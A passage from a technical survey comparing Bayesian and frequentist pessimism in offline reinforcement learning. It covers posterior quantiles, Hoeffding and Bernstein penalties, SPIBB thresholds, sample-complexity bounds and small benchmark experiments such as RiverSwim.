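The two levels are not symmetric: with 50 states and $\delta=0.05$, the lower is 0.001 and the upper is 0.981. The upper tail can be less strict because $\rho^*$ is itself a low quantile. A 5% quantile is at most some number if the return is at or below that number with probability at least 5%, so the failure probabilities in the upper tail may add up to 95%.

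The theorem's bound takes the maximum over all pairs, including those that no good policy uses. The coverage bound avoids this weakness. In the opening example, the difference between the quantiles is about 0.25 for action A, which has 100 trials, and 0.83 for action B, which has four. If values lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, the theorem's bound is informative only if the largest difference is below 0.11. For a success rate like A's, that takes about 500 visits to the least-visited pair. An intermediate step in the proof gives a sharper bound, which covers only the pairs used by the policy that achieves $\rho^*$. The proof then replaces that policy's actions with the worst ones.

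Lobo and colleagues show that, in the limit of large datasets, $\sqrt N(\rho^*-\hat\rho)$ is at most $2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S)\,\sigma_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest value of $\gamma^2\,\text{Var}_p(V)/\mu(s,a)$ over all state-action pairs. The number of states affects this bound through the quantile, which grows slowly, and through $\sigma_{\max}$. At least one pair has a share $\mu(s,a)$ of the records no larger than $1/(SA)$, so if the variances are similar, $\sigma_{\max}^2$ grows at least in proportion to $SA$.

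### How fast the computed value approaches the true value

For a single fixed policy, Song and colleagues describe the error of the quantile update more precisely. They assume that the data come from one long run of that policy and that each state $s$ receives a stable share $\bar n_s$ of the $N$ records. As $N$ grows, the error in the one-step estimate at $s$, measured at the policy's true value function, is approximately normal with

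$$\text{mean}\ \ z_\beta\,\frac{\sigma(s)}{\sqrt N},\qquad \text{standard deviation}\ \ \frac{\sigma(s)}{\sqrt N},\qquad \sigma(s)^2=\frac{\text{Var}_p(V^\pi)}{\bar n_s},$$

where $z_\beta=\Phi^{-1}(\beta)$ is −1.645 at the 5% level. The mean is the deliberate pessimism, and the standard deviation is ordinary sampling error. Both shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, so more data make the pessimism smaller but not smaller relative to the noise.

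The one-step estimate is therefore too high in about 5% of large datasets, so the Bayesian quantile also has approximately the right frequentist error rate. Any fixed prior with positive pseudo-counts gives the same limit.

The difference between the policy's computed and true values is the sum of these errors over later states, weighted by $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$, where $P_\pi$ is the policy's transition matrix. It is therefore also asymptotically normal and of order $1/\sqrt N$. As with the earlier chain of quantiles, the computed value is more pessimistic than a 5% quantile.

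The theorem does not bound the loss of a policy chosen from the data. It also requires every state to receive a fixed share of the data as the dataset grows, so it doesn't apply to the rarely visited state-action pairs where pessimism has the largest effect.

### Keeping the old policy where counts are low

All these bounds are weak when the optimal policy uses pairs that the data barely cover. Safe policy improvement aims only for a new policy that is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than $\zeta$ worse than the behavior policy that collected the data. Coverage is less of a problem for this goal because the data automatically cover the pairs that the behavior policy uses most.

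Petrik and colleagues compare the new and old policies in the same model and maximise the worst-case difference in return, so that errors affecting both policies equally cancel out. A simpler test would accept a new policy only if its lowest plausible return exceeds the highest plausible return of the old one, but they point out that even the old policy may fail this test against itself. Maximising the worst-case difference is NP-hard, and the optimal policy may have to be randomised. Their approximate algorithm makes the problem tractable by assuming that the estimated transition probabilities are exact for the states and actions the old policy visits.

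A simpler method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), uses a count threshold $N_\wedge$. If an action's visit count in a state is at or below the threshold, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the behavior policy. The planner reassigns the remaining probability by optimising in the plug-in model.

With a threshold of 10, SPIBB would make the second firm in the two-dataset example keep using the good action 2% of the time and the other action 98% of the time. The loss would be 0.196 per decision, almost the same as for the quantile update. SPIBB protects the firm from doing worse than before, but it can't increase the use of a rarely used action, even if that action is better.

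The threshold that guarantees a given $\zeta$ is

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest absolute value. The term $2^S$ comes from a bound on the L1 error that allows for every subset of next states. Its logarithm grows in proportion to $S$, so the required count does too. This is the same cost of protecting every value function at once that makes L1 credible regions so wide.

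### Splitting transitions into two-way choices

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, reduce this data requirement by treating a transition as a series of two-way choices. The first choice is between state 1 and all the others. If the system doesn't move to state 1, the next choice is between state 2 and the remaining states, and so on. Each choice after the first gets an artificial state with no reward and no discounting, so every policy keeps its value. This larger MDP is used only to prove a lower threshold for the original one, so the planner never has to build it.

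For the earlier three-state example with counts of 3, 2 and 5, the first choice has a record of 3 against 7, and the second has 2 against 5. With a uniform prior on each choice, the posteriors are Beta(4, 8) and Beta(3, 6). No choice has more than two outcomes, so $2^S$ becomes $2^2$. The price is a larger number of states, up to $S^2A$, but this number appears only inside the logarithm:

$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{8S^2A^2}{\delta}$$

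This threshold is lower than the standard one whenever $2^S>4SA$, which with four actions means seven or more states. A second version lowers the threshold further by replacing the general L1 bound with the width of a Beta credible interval.

The table gives the number of visits per pair that each formula requires for $A=4$, $V_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\delta=\zeta=0.1$.

| States | Standard SPIBB | Two-way choices, L1 bound | Two-way choices, Beta interval |
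|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |

Having ten times as many states makes the standard threshold nine times as high but raises the new ones by only about a third. But Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that more than 10 million visits per pair is infeasible in practice. The requirement is so large mainly because of the factor $32/(\zeta^2(1-\gamma)^2)$, which is 1.28 million here and does not depend on the number of states. With 100 visits per pair and 100 states, the Beta version guarantees only that the new policy is at most about 40 worse, although values lie between −1 and 1.

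The figures for the Beta interval use a width of $1-2I^{-1}$, where $I^{-1}$ is the relevant lower quantile of the Beta distribution. The printed theorem omits the factor of 2, but the paper's lemma and summary table include it. The factor is necessary because $I^{-1}$ approaches one half as the count grows, so a width of $1-I^{-1}$ would never fall below one half.

With three next states, uniform priors on the separate choices give prior means of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the prior depends on the arbitrary order of the states. A uniform Dirichlet prior gives each state a mean of 1/3. It corresponds to a Beta(1, 2) prior on the first choice and a uniform prior on the second, so the posterior for the first choice is Beta(4, 9) instead of Beta(4, 8).

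Wienhöft and colleagues note the difference in their appendix and show that the interval width is still valid. This is because the Dirichlet prior adds at least as many pseudo-counts to each choice as a uniform prior does, and the maximum width shrinks as the total count grows. Another step of the proof deserves more scrutiny because it applies the error bound only to the first choice at each pair, although later choices have fewer records (7 instead of 10 in this example).

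Because the thresholds required for the guarantee are so high, users of SPIBB tune $N_\wedge$ instead. Wienhöft and colleagues also did this in their experiments. They chose a threshold for standard SPIBB, computed the $\zeta$ it guarantees, and found the two lower thresholds that give the same $\zeta$ under the new bounds. They then ran SPIBB with all three thresholds on a Gridworld and a river-paddling problem called Wet Chicken, each with 25 states, and on Resource Gathering, with 376 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times for every dataset size.

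On all three benchmarks, the lower thresholds led to a near-optimal policy with less data. In the Gridworld, the Beta version began to improve on the behavior policy with about half as much data as standard SPIBB. Planning in the plug-in model was unreliable. On every benchmark, the average of its worst runs fell well below the behavior policy's performance for several dataset sizes.

These results support using a lower threshold, but they do not test the guarantee, which was too weak to matter at the thresholds used. A lower threshold also lets any planner depart from the old policy sooner, regardless of the theory behind it. The theory shows how far the threshold can fall without weakening the formal guarantee.

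## Frequentist penalties compared with posterior radii

The visit thresholds for SPIBB come from a frequentist bound on the L1 error. A frequentist planner can also use such bounds to set the radius in pessimistic value iteration.

### Penalties from three inequalities

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of visits $n$ and the range $b$ of the next-state values, meaning the largest minus the smallest. For a value vector $V$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

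$$p^\top V\ \ge\ \hat p^\top V-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The Hoeffding penalty ignores the variance, so it has to allow for the largest possible standard deviation, which is $b/2$ for values with range $b$. At the one-sided 5% level, it subtracts 2.45 times the largest possible standard error, whereas a normal approximation would subtract 1.645 times the actual standard error.

The L1 bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality. The L1 distance between $\hat p$ and $p$ is the largest value of $(\hat p-p)^\top x$ over the $2^S$ vectors $x$ whose entries are all $1$ or $-1$. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of these vectors at each of the $SA$ state-action pairs, and splitting $\delta$ equally among them, gives

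$$\|\hat p-p\|_1\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac2n\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

With a frequentist L1 radius, the planner moves probability mass equal to half the radius to the worst next state, as it does with a credible region. The frequentist radius scales as $\sqrt{S/n}$ for every action, even one that has always led to the same state. An L1 credible region can be much smaller for such an action.

Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. In a common version, the planner estimates the variance by the sample variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the next-state values and subtracts

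$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The second term is needed because a small sample can make the variance look too small. Suppose an action succeeded in 990 of 1,000 trials, with success worth 1 and failure 0. At the 5% level, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.039, Bernstein's subtracts 0.017, and the exact calculation described below subtracts 0.007.

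Li and colleagues use a Bernstein penalty in an algorithm called VI-LCB, short for value iteration with lower confidence bounds. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $N$ records in total, the planner subtracts

$$\min\left\{\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{cL\,\text{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}{n}},\ \frac{2cL}{(1-\gamma)\,n}\right\},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right\}+\frac5N,\qquad L=\ln\frac{N}{(1-\gamma)\delta},$$

from $r+\gamma\hat p^\top V$ and raises any negative result to zero. Their proof works with $c=144$. An unvisited pair gets a penalty of at least the whole range of values, so its value is zero.

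For problems with $H$ steps, Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use a penalty of the same form with smaller constants:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\iota\,\text{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}{n}}+\frac{14H\iota}{n},\qquad \iota=\ln\frac{HSA}{\delta}.$$

### The same ten visits under each method

In the three-state example with counts of 3, 2 and 5 and $V=(0,0,1)$, the observed frequency of the third state is 0.5. The table gives lower limits on that state's probability, assuming this is the only state-action pair.

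| Method at the 5% level | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| L1 bound | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0 |
| Hoeffding | 0.11 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.222 |
| Dirichlet quantile, flat prior | 0.245 |

The L1 bound allows a distance of 1.01, so the worst case takes all the probability away from the third state. The second term of the Bernstein bound alone is 0.96 here, nearly the whole range.

The Clopper–Pearson limit is also frequentist but is close to the Bayesian limit, so most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.245 comes from the looseness of Hoeffding's inequality, not from the frequentist guarantee.

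### Clopper–Pearson as a posterior

If an action succeeded $k$ times in $n$ trials, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit is the success probability $g$ at which $k$ or more successes would occur with probability $\delta$. If the true success probability is below $g$, the probability of $k$ or more successes is less than $\delta$.

To connect this limit to a posterior, draw $n$ independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1, and count a number below $g$ as a success. There are at least $k$ successes exactly when the $k$-th smallest number is below $g$. That number follows $\text{Beta}(k,\,n-k+1)$, so

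$$\Pr(k\text{ or more successes})=\Pr\big(\text{Beta}(k,\,n-k+1)\le g\big).$$

Setting this to $\delta$ makes $g$ the $\delta$-quantile of $\text{Beta}(k,\,n-k+1)$. That distribution is the posterior from a prior with no pseudo-counts for success and one for failure (the imagined visit to the worst state).

For the ten visits, the Clopper–Pearson limit uses Beta(5, 6), while the flat prior on three states gives a Beta(6, 7) posterior. The Bayesian limit is higher because the flat prior also adds one success that was not observed.

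### Next states with more than two values

Gaffke, in *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean*, proposed the generalisation to more than two values. The test takes non-negative observations and asks whether their means could all be 1 or less. It adds a zero to the sample $x_1,\dots,x_n$, draws random weights $D_0,\dots,D_n$ from a flat Dirichlet distribution, and computes

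$$K(x)=\Pr\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n x_iD_i\le1\Big).$$

A small $K$ is evidence that at least one mean is above 1. Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* that if the observations are independent and no mean exceeds 1, then for any level $\alpha$, the probability that $K \le \alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. According to Abraham, researchers had previously proved this only for special cases, including two-outcome data.

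To test whether the expected next-state value could be $m$, the planner subtracts the lowest value in $V$ from each observed value and divides by $m$ minus that lowest value. Records that led to the same state have the same value, so their weights add up to a Dirichlet weight with that state's count as its parameter. The added zero becomes one extra count on the worst state. The test rejects the values of $m$ below a low quantile of $p^\top V$ under this Dirichlet distribution.

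With $V=(2,1,0)$ and the same ten visits, the 5% limit is about 0.34, compared with 0.03 from Hoeffding's inequality and about 0.475 from the flat-prior posterior. The true value is 0.8. The flat prior matters more here because two of its three imagined visits go to states better than the worst one.

In Abraham's three-outcome comparison, the average width with 10 observations was 0.47 for Gaffke's two-sided 95% interval, 0.73 for Hoeffding's and 1.00 for the empirical Bernstein interval, which covered the whole range. With 30 observations, the widths were 0.27, 0.47 and 0.85.

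*A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* constructs a valid interval that is never wider than Gaffke's and sometimes narrower, though the gains are too small to matter in typical applications. This doesn't contradict the optimality proved in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, because the improved interval ranks the possible samples in a different order.

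The interval also stays efficient when the required error probability shrinks as the data grow, which helps a planner that splits $\delta$ among hundreds of pairs. In the strictest case covered by the proof, the limits depend on the smallest relative entropy to a distribution with a given mean. The same kind of quantity governs the tail of a Dirichlet posterior.

Abraham's algorithm also removes the sampling problem that strict levels cause, by using the Gamma construction to write the tail probability as an integral and evaluating it numerically. Computing an interval takes at most 0.3 milliseconds, regardless of the number of visits, and the error stays tiny even at a level of $10^{-12}$. The software accepts general Dirichlet parameters, so it works for ordinary posteriors too. For 250 pairs and 66 rounds of value iteration, the planner needs 16,500 quantiles, which would take about five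 seconds at that speed.

### Comparing the terms

The posterior standard-deviation radius has no separate $1/n$ term, but the pseudo-counts supply one. Measuring the spread of $V$ around $\hat p^\top V$ instead of the posterior mean can only increase it, which gives

$$z\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_{\bar p}(V)}{n+\alpha_0+1}}\ \le\ z\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_{\hat p}(V)}{n}}+\frac{z\sqrt{\alpha_0}\,D}{n}.$$

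Here $D^2$ is the average squared distance between the next state's value and $\hat p^\top V$ when the next state follows the prior mean. $D$ is at most the range $b$.

The leading term of the posterior radius has the same form as Bernstein's, with $z$ in place of a constant times the square root of a logarithm. The prior determines the $1/n$ term, whereas in Bernstein's inequality that term comes from the worst case.

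The next table shows the sizes for 50 states, five actions, a million records, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$. For Yin and Wang, it uses $H=10$, which gives the same range of values. The posterior rows use the 0.0002 level for each pair.

| Penalty | Standard errors subtracted | Second term, in units of $b/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| VI-LCB | 52 | 5,500 |
| Yin and Wang | 6.6 | 150 |
| Posterior, flat prior | 3.5 | at most 25 |
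| Posterior, Perks prior | 3.5 | at most 3.5 |

An exact limit is a standard for judging the second column. If all $n$ visits led to the best state, this limit at the 0.0002 level subtracts about $8.5\,b/n$, because a transition to the worst state could have gone unseen. VI-LCB's penalty is about 650 times as large, and Yin and Wang's penalty is about 18 times as large. A smaller penalty isn't necessarily better, since the Perks prior subtracts too little.

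The constants matter most at low counts. With $c=144$, VI-LCB assigns a value of zero to any state-action pair with fewer than about 5,500 visits. The variance term becomes the larger of the penalty's two terms only after at least 44,000 visits. Anyone using the method on a small dataset would have to choose a smaller constant and give up the formal guarantee.

However, VI-LCB's penalty avoids a fault of the plain standard-deviation radius, which can lower an action's value when one of its outcomes improves. VI-LCB uses the variance term only when it exceeds the $1/n$ term, which implies

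$$\sqrt{\frac{cL}{n}}\ \le\ \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\sigma}{2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $V$ under $\hat p$. Raising $V_i$ by a small amount raises $\gamma\hat p^\top V$ at the rate $\gamma\hat p_i$. It raises the penalty at the rate $\hat p_i\sqrt{cL/n}\,(V_i-\hat p^\top V)/\sigma$, which is at most $\hat p_i/2$ because no value is more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ above the mean. The update is therefore monotone if $\gamma\ge1/2$, the condition that Li and colleagues impose.

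A Bayesian planner can also subtract the larger of two terms, $k\sigma/\sqrt{m+1}$ and $k^2b/(m+1)$. Here $k$ is the multiple, $m=n+\alpha_0$, $\sigma$ is now computed under $\bar p$, and $b$ is a fixed upper bound on the range of values. The same calculation shows that the update is then monotone.

Clipping high values is another remedy. Chen and colleagues give a formula for the worst case over all transition vectors within chi-squared divergence $\rho$ of $\hat p$:

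$$\max_{a}\Big\{\hat p^\top[V]_a-\sqrt{\rho\,\text{Var}_{\hat p}([V]_a)}\Big\},$$

where $[V]_a$ lowers every value above $a$ to $a$, and $a$ lies between the lowest and highest values in $V$. Without the clipping, this is the standard-deviation penalty. With it, the update is a minimum over a fixed set, so it is monotone for every $V$. For the posterior $\text{Dir}(10,10,1)$ with $V=(0,0,1)$, the plain penalty at $k=1.645$ gave $-0.027$. Applying the formula to the posterior mean, with $\rho=k^2/22$, gives 0.

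### How much data the best penalty needs

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, VI-LCB finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum if the number of records is of order

$$\frac{S\,C^*_{\text{clipped}}}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $C^*_{\text{clipped}}$ is the clipped concentrability coefficient. They also construct pairs of MDPs that no algorithm can reliably tell apart with fewer records than this order. The rate is therefore minimax optimal, meaning that no method can improve on it for the hardest problems.

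The planner can find a good policy from far fewer records than the $S^2A$ entries in the transition table, without estimating the whole model well.

In earlier analyses with a Hoeffding penalty, the number of records required scaled as $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$ instead of $(1-\gamma)^{-3}$, which is 10,000 times as many at $\gamma=0.99$. One of the two extra factors of $(1-\gamma)^{-1}$ comes from ignoring the variance, and the other comes from using fresh records in each round of value iteration.

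Some later algorithms reached the optimal rate only for very large datasets. One, for problems with $H$ steps, needed on the order of $H^9SC^*$ records, or about $5\times10^{11}SC^*$ for 20 steps. VI-LCB has no such minimum, and its rate holds at every accuracy.

But the rate is a poor guide to how much data a real planner needs. For 50 states, $C^*_{\text{clipped}}=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression equals 10 million. With the constants in the proof and $\delta=0.05$, the guarantee requires about $1.3\times10^{15}$ records, while the matching lower bound rules out success only below about 400. The simpler coverage bound, with a radius of three standard errors, would require 730 million.

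Minimax results also describe the hardest problems, and most problems are easier. The bound of Yin and Wang depends on the particular MDP and dataset. With $n$ now the number of recorded episodes, its main term is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}d^*_h(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_{P}(V^*_{h+1})}{n\,d^\mu_h(s,a)}},$$

up to a constant and a logarithm. Here $d^*_h$ and $d^\mu_h$ are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the data collector visit a pair at step $h$, and the variance is that of the next-state value under the true probabilities. Only random transitions contribute. If 2 of 20 steps are random and the others deterministic, the sum has 2 terms instead of 20. In a fully deterministic system it vanishes, and the remaining loss shrinks like $1/n$.

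Substituting the posterior standard-deviation radius into the earlier coverage bound gives the same kind of sum, weighted by the optimal policy's visits. The Bayesian radius therefore adapts to easy problems in the same way, provided it covers the estimation errors.

Yin and Wang also prove a lower bound for individual problems, but it is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{H/\bar d}$, where $\bar d$ is the smallest positive visit probability in the data. With $H=20$ steps and $\bar d=0.001$, the factor is about 140. They are therefore generous in calling the result nearly optimal for each problem, although a separate minimax bound does match.

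Their method also works when the optimal policy uses pairs missing from the data. It sends every unvisited pair to an artificial state with no reward, much like the Bayesian planner's assumed visit to the worst state. This adds a term to the loss bound for the reward that the optimal policy would collect after leaving the covered pairs. If it leaves them at step 6 of 20 with probability 0.1, the extra term is 1.5, and more episodes from the same collector do not reduce it.

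*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) presents single-policy concentrability as the key metric for offline learning. In November 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that methods which estimate a model reach the optimal rate in the simulator, online and offline settings. They leave open whether methods that avoid storing a model, such as Q-learning, can also reach this rate in every regime without losing their memory advantage. For the quantile update, the bound by Lobo and colleagues still takes a maximum over all pairs, so the frequentist theory of the loss is more developed.

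### When the value function depends on the same data

Hoeffding's, Bernstein's and Gaffke's bounds assume that $V$ is fixed before the data arrive, but a planner's $V$ may be high exactly where the observed frequencies are too high.

In the three-state example, suppose the true transition vector is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$ and the dataset contains ten visits. For $V=(0,0,1)$, the 5% Clopper–Pearson limit is too high in 1.1% of datasets. In 11% of datasets, the limit is too high for at least one of the six nonconstant 0–1 vectors, so an adversary who sees the data before choosing $V$ from these six can pick one for which the limit fails.

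Unlike an adversary's $V$, a planner's $V$ depends on a pair's own records only if the system can return to that pair. If the MDP has no loops and the records are independent draws, the values of the next states come entirely from other pairs' records. Applying Gaffke's bound to each pair at level $\delta/(SA)$ then gives a valid lower confidence limit for the value of the whole policy. This argument is weaker when the data are complete episodes, because the outcomes at one pair determine how often the data reach later ones. Li and colleagues remove this dependence by subsampling the data in two stages.

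When the MDP has loops, a proof can cover all value functions at once, as the L1 bound does, though the resulting $2^S$ term loosens the bound. Splitting the records among the rounds of value iteration also works, but leaves fewer records for each round.

Li and colleagues use a leave-one-out argument, which allows a much smaller penalty. For each state $s$, they construct a second MDP in which $s$ always leads back to itself and gives a fixed reward $x$ per step, while everything else stays as estimated. The value function of this MDP does not depend on the records from $s$, so an ordinary Bernstein inequality applies to those records.

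If $x=(1-\gamma)\hat V(s)$, the imaginary MDP and the planner's MDP have the same value function. This $x$ depends on the data, but it is a single number between 0 and 1, so the proof can use a fine grid of values. The number of grid points appears only inside a logarithm, which is why VI-LCB's penalty has $N$ inside a logarithm. The term $5/N$ covers small errors, including those from rounding to the grid.

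The argument uses only the two properties behind the convergence of value iteration, so it also works for Gaffke's bound if the records are independent draws. Rounding to a grid with spacing 0.001 adds an error of at most 0.1% of the value range to each one-step estimate. With 250 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, each bound must then hold at level $0.0002/1000=2\times10^{-7}$. The planner would subtract about 5.1 standard errors for a well-visited pair and about $15\,b/n$ for an unseen worst state, whereas VI-LCB subtracts 52 standard errors and $5{,}500\,b/n$.

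### What each guarantee promises

A 95% credible limit is correct with probability 95% given the observed data, if the prior describes how likely the possible transition vectors were. A 95% confidence limit is correct in at least 95% of the datasets that any fixed MDP could produce. It does not provide a probability for the transition vector given a particular dataset.

The next table gives the share of ten-visit datasets in which the 5% lower limit on the third state's probability is above the true probability. The Dirichlet column uses the flat prior on three states.

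| True probability | Dirichlet quantile | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 100% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 7.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The Dirichlet column averages exactly 5% over true probabilities drawn from the prior. The limit always fails if the true probability is below 0.0043, but the prior puts only 0.9% probability on such values. When the third state never occurs, the limit is 0.0043, so the error is also tiny.

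The Clopper–Pearson column never exceeds 5%, but the limit's reliability varies with the dataset. If the third state never occurred, the limit is zero and cannot exceed the true probability. If it occurred five times, a planner with the flat prior would assign a 3.2% chance that the true probability is below the limit.

The guarantees also differ when the data collector uses the results so far to decide when to stop. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and the collector checks the Clopper–Pearson limit after every trial and stops once the limit exceeds one half. The collector stops within 13 trials 7.9% of the time, although the limit's failure rate is at most 5% at any sample size fixed in advance. A frequentist can restore the guarantee with a wider bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, so the credible statement still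 holds on average over the prior, but its failure rate for a particular true probability can also rise.

### When large datasets make the methods agree

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the prior stops mattering as $n$ grows. Suppose the number of next states is fixed, all of them have positive true probability, and the prior density is positive and continuous near the true vector. The posterior of $\sqrt n\,(p-\hat p)$ then approaches a normal distribution with covariance $\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, and the scaled sampling error of $\hat p$ has the same limit. Credible and confidence limits therefore agree to leading order, as Song and colleagues found for the quantile update.

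For a probability near one half, the lower limits are close after only a few visits. With five occurrences in ten visits, the normal approximation gives 0.240, the Clopper–Pearson limit is 0.222, and the Dirichlet quantile is 0.245.

Near the boundary of the simplex, the normal approximation is accurate only if both $n$ and the expected number of visits to each relevant next state are large. In Abraham's comparison, the interval based on this approximation covered the mean of some distributions only 12% of the time with 10 observations and 31% with 30.

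Suppose a harmful transition has probability $1/n$ and the dataset contains $n$ observations. The number of occurrences is then approximately Poisson with mean 1, so about 37% of such datasets contain none. For these datasets, the Perks prior with 100 states gives a 95% upper limit of $0.0034/n$, far below the true probability. The limit therefore fails in at least 37% of datasets, however large $n$ is. Putting one full pseudo-count on the harmful state raises the limit to about $3/n$, which is above the true probability.

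Deterministic transitions are on the boundary. After $n$ visits that all led to the same state, the remaining uncertainty is of order $1/n$ and depends on the pseudo-counts of the other states. As $n$ grows, the ratio between the limits under two different priors stays about the same, so the theorem never removes the prior's influence at state-action pairs with deterministic transitions.

### Answers to the main objections

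The main frequentist objection is that nobody has a well-founded prior for thousands of transition vectors, so a stated 95% may mean little. A Bayesian can answer by putting one pseudo-count on the worst next state. The resulting quantile is also an exact confidence limit for a fixed $V$, and the leave-one-out argument extends the guarantee to a computed $V$ with a modest loss.

Bayesians object that frequentist penalties are too large to be useful and protect against datasets that never occurred. The comparison at ten visits shows that the penalties need not be too large, since an exact frequentist limit is only 0.023 below the Bayesian one. The objection about other datasets is stronger for a planner with a single log and reliable prior knowledge than for an organisation that plans for many unrelated systems. With confidence limits, such an organisation can expect at most a share $\delta$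 of its guarantees to fail, even if its prior describes the systems poorly.

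## What experiments on small benchmark problems found

Three studies, all co-authored by Marek Petrik, test pessimism based on a posterior in small MDPs. Petrik and Russell measured how often a computed lower bound was too high. Behzadian and colleagues compared how high the bounds were, and Lobo and colleagues compared how well the chosen policies performed in unfavourable models. In most of these tests, methods based on the posterior quantile beat credible regions, and credible regions beat Hoeffding bounds. But the designs favour the Bayesian methods in several ways, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

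### One update with five next states

Petrik and Russell's simplest test has a single state-action pair with five possible next states, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. They drew the true transition vector from a flat Dirichlet prior, simulated 200 datasets of each size and computed lower bounds on the expected value at the 95% level. A violation occurs when the bound is above the true value.

The Hoeffding bound and the L1 credible region had no violations. RSVF, which fits the ambiguity set to the value function, had violations in about 5% of datasets, the target rate. Its bounds were also the closest of the three to the true value, followed by the credible region's. The mean model's estimate was closer still, but it offers no protection against overestimates.

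With one fixed value vector, RSVF's bound is the posterior quantile. The paper's description doesn't make clear whether each dataset had its own true transition vector drawn from the prior or all 200 datasets shared one. If each had its own, a 5% quantile would by definition fail in 5% of datasets on average, so the result would only confirm that the code works. If they shared one, the failure rate would depend on that vector, and the match with the target would be partly luck. With 200 datasets, the measured rate also has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

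Petrik and Russell repeated the test using the informative prior from their inventory problem. The credible region improved on the Hoeffding bound by much more than before. RSVF was again tighter, and the violation rates barely changed.

### What a violation rate of zero costs

A bound that never fails when the target allows 5% failures is lower than it needs to be. To see by how much, suppose the five next states are equally likely and the dataset contains 100 visits. With a flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the expected value is 0.137. The table gives approximate results for this case, calculated from the formulas rather than the experiment.

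| Method at the 5% level | Amount subtracted | In posterior standard deviations | Expected violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior quantile | 0.23 | 1.6 | 5% |
| L1 credible region | 0.51 | 3.7 | about 0.01% |
| L1 Hoeffding bound | 0.72 | 5.2 | under 0.0001% |

At these rates, we would expect about 0.02 violations of the credible region in 200 datasets, so observing none is unsurprising. The amount each method subtracts shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the credible region needs about five times as many visits as the quantile to subtract as little, and the Hoeffding bound about ten times as many.

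A bound that is too low does not always lead to a worse policy. If the estimates for all actions fall by similar amounts, the planner still picks the same action, but the guarantee is looser. Someone relying on that guarantee may then reject a good policy or pay for unnecessary data. The choice can change when the extra pessimism is uneven, for example when one action can lead to many more next states than another.

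Petrik and Russell's main score is the absolute difference between the true return of the optimal policy and the computed bound. A high score can therefore mean that the planner chose a poor policy, or that it chose a good one and underestimated its return.

### RiverSwim and a population model

RiverSwim is a standard test in which a swimmer can drift downstream to a small reward or struggle upstream to a large one. An overly cautious planner chooses the small reward. The version used by Behzadian and colleagues has six states, with a reward of 5 at the downstream end and 10,000 at the upstream end. In the middle states, an attempt to swim upstream succeeds with probability 0.3, leaves the swimmer in place with probability 0.6 and moves the swimmer one state downstream with probability 0.1.

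Petrik and Russell gave each state the same number of samples and repeated the test 100 times with a flat prior over all states. The credible region improved only slightly on the Hoeffding bound, which they attribute to the uninformative prior. Their Hoeffding baseline also had an advantage because it ruled out unseen transitions, whereas the flat prior gave pseudo-counts to all states, even though a RiverSwim action can lead to at most three. RSVF again gave much tighter bounds than the credible region.

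None of the robust methods had a violation, and Petrik and Russell conclude that even RSVF is too conservative. Much of this conservatism comes from splitting the allowed error among the state-action pairs. With six states and two actions, each pair gets a level of 0.42%, which corresponds to about 2.6 standard deviations instead of 1.6. A policy uses six pairs, so if their posteriors are independent, the chance that at least one of its one-step estimates is too high is about 2.5%. Even then, the other five estimates are usually low enough to keep the policy's estimated total value below its true value.

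If the true violation rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no violations in 100 tests would be only 0.6%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the rate is below the target, but it is compatible with any rate up to about 3%. RiverSwim also specifies its own transition probabilities, so they were presumably not drawn from the prior. The result therefore applies to only one MDP, and the same prior could fail much more often in another.

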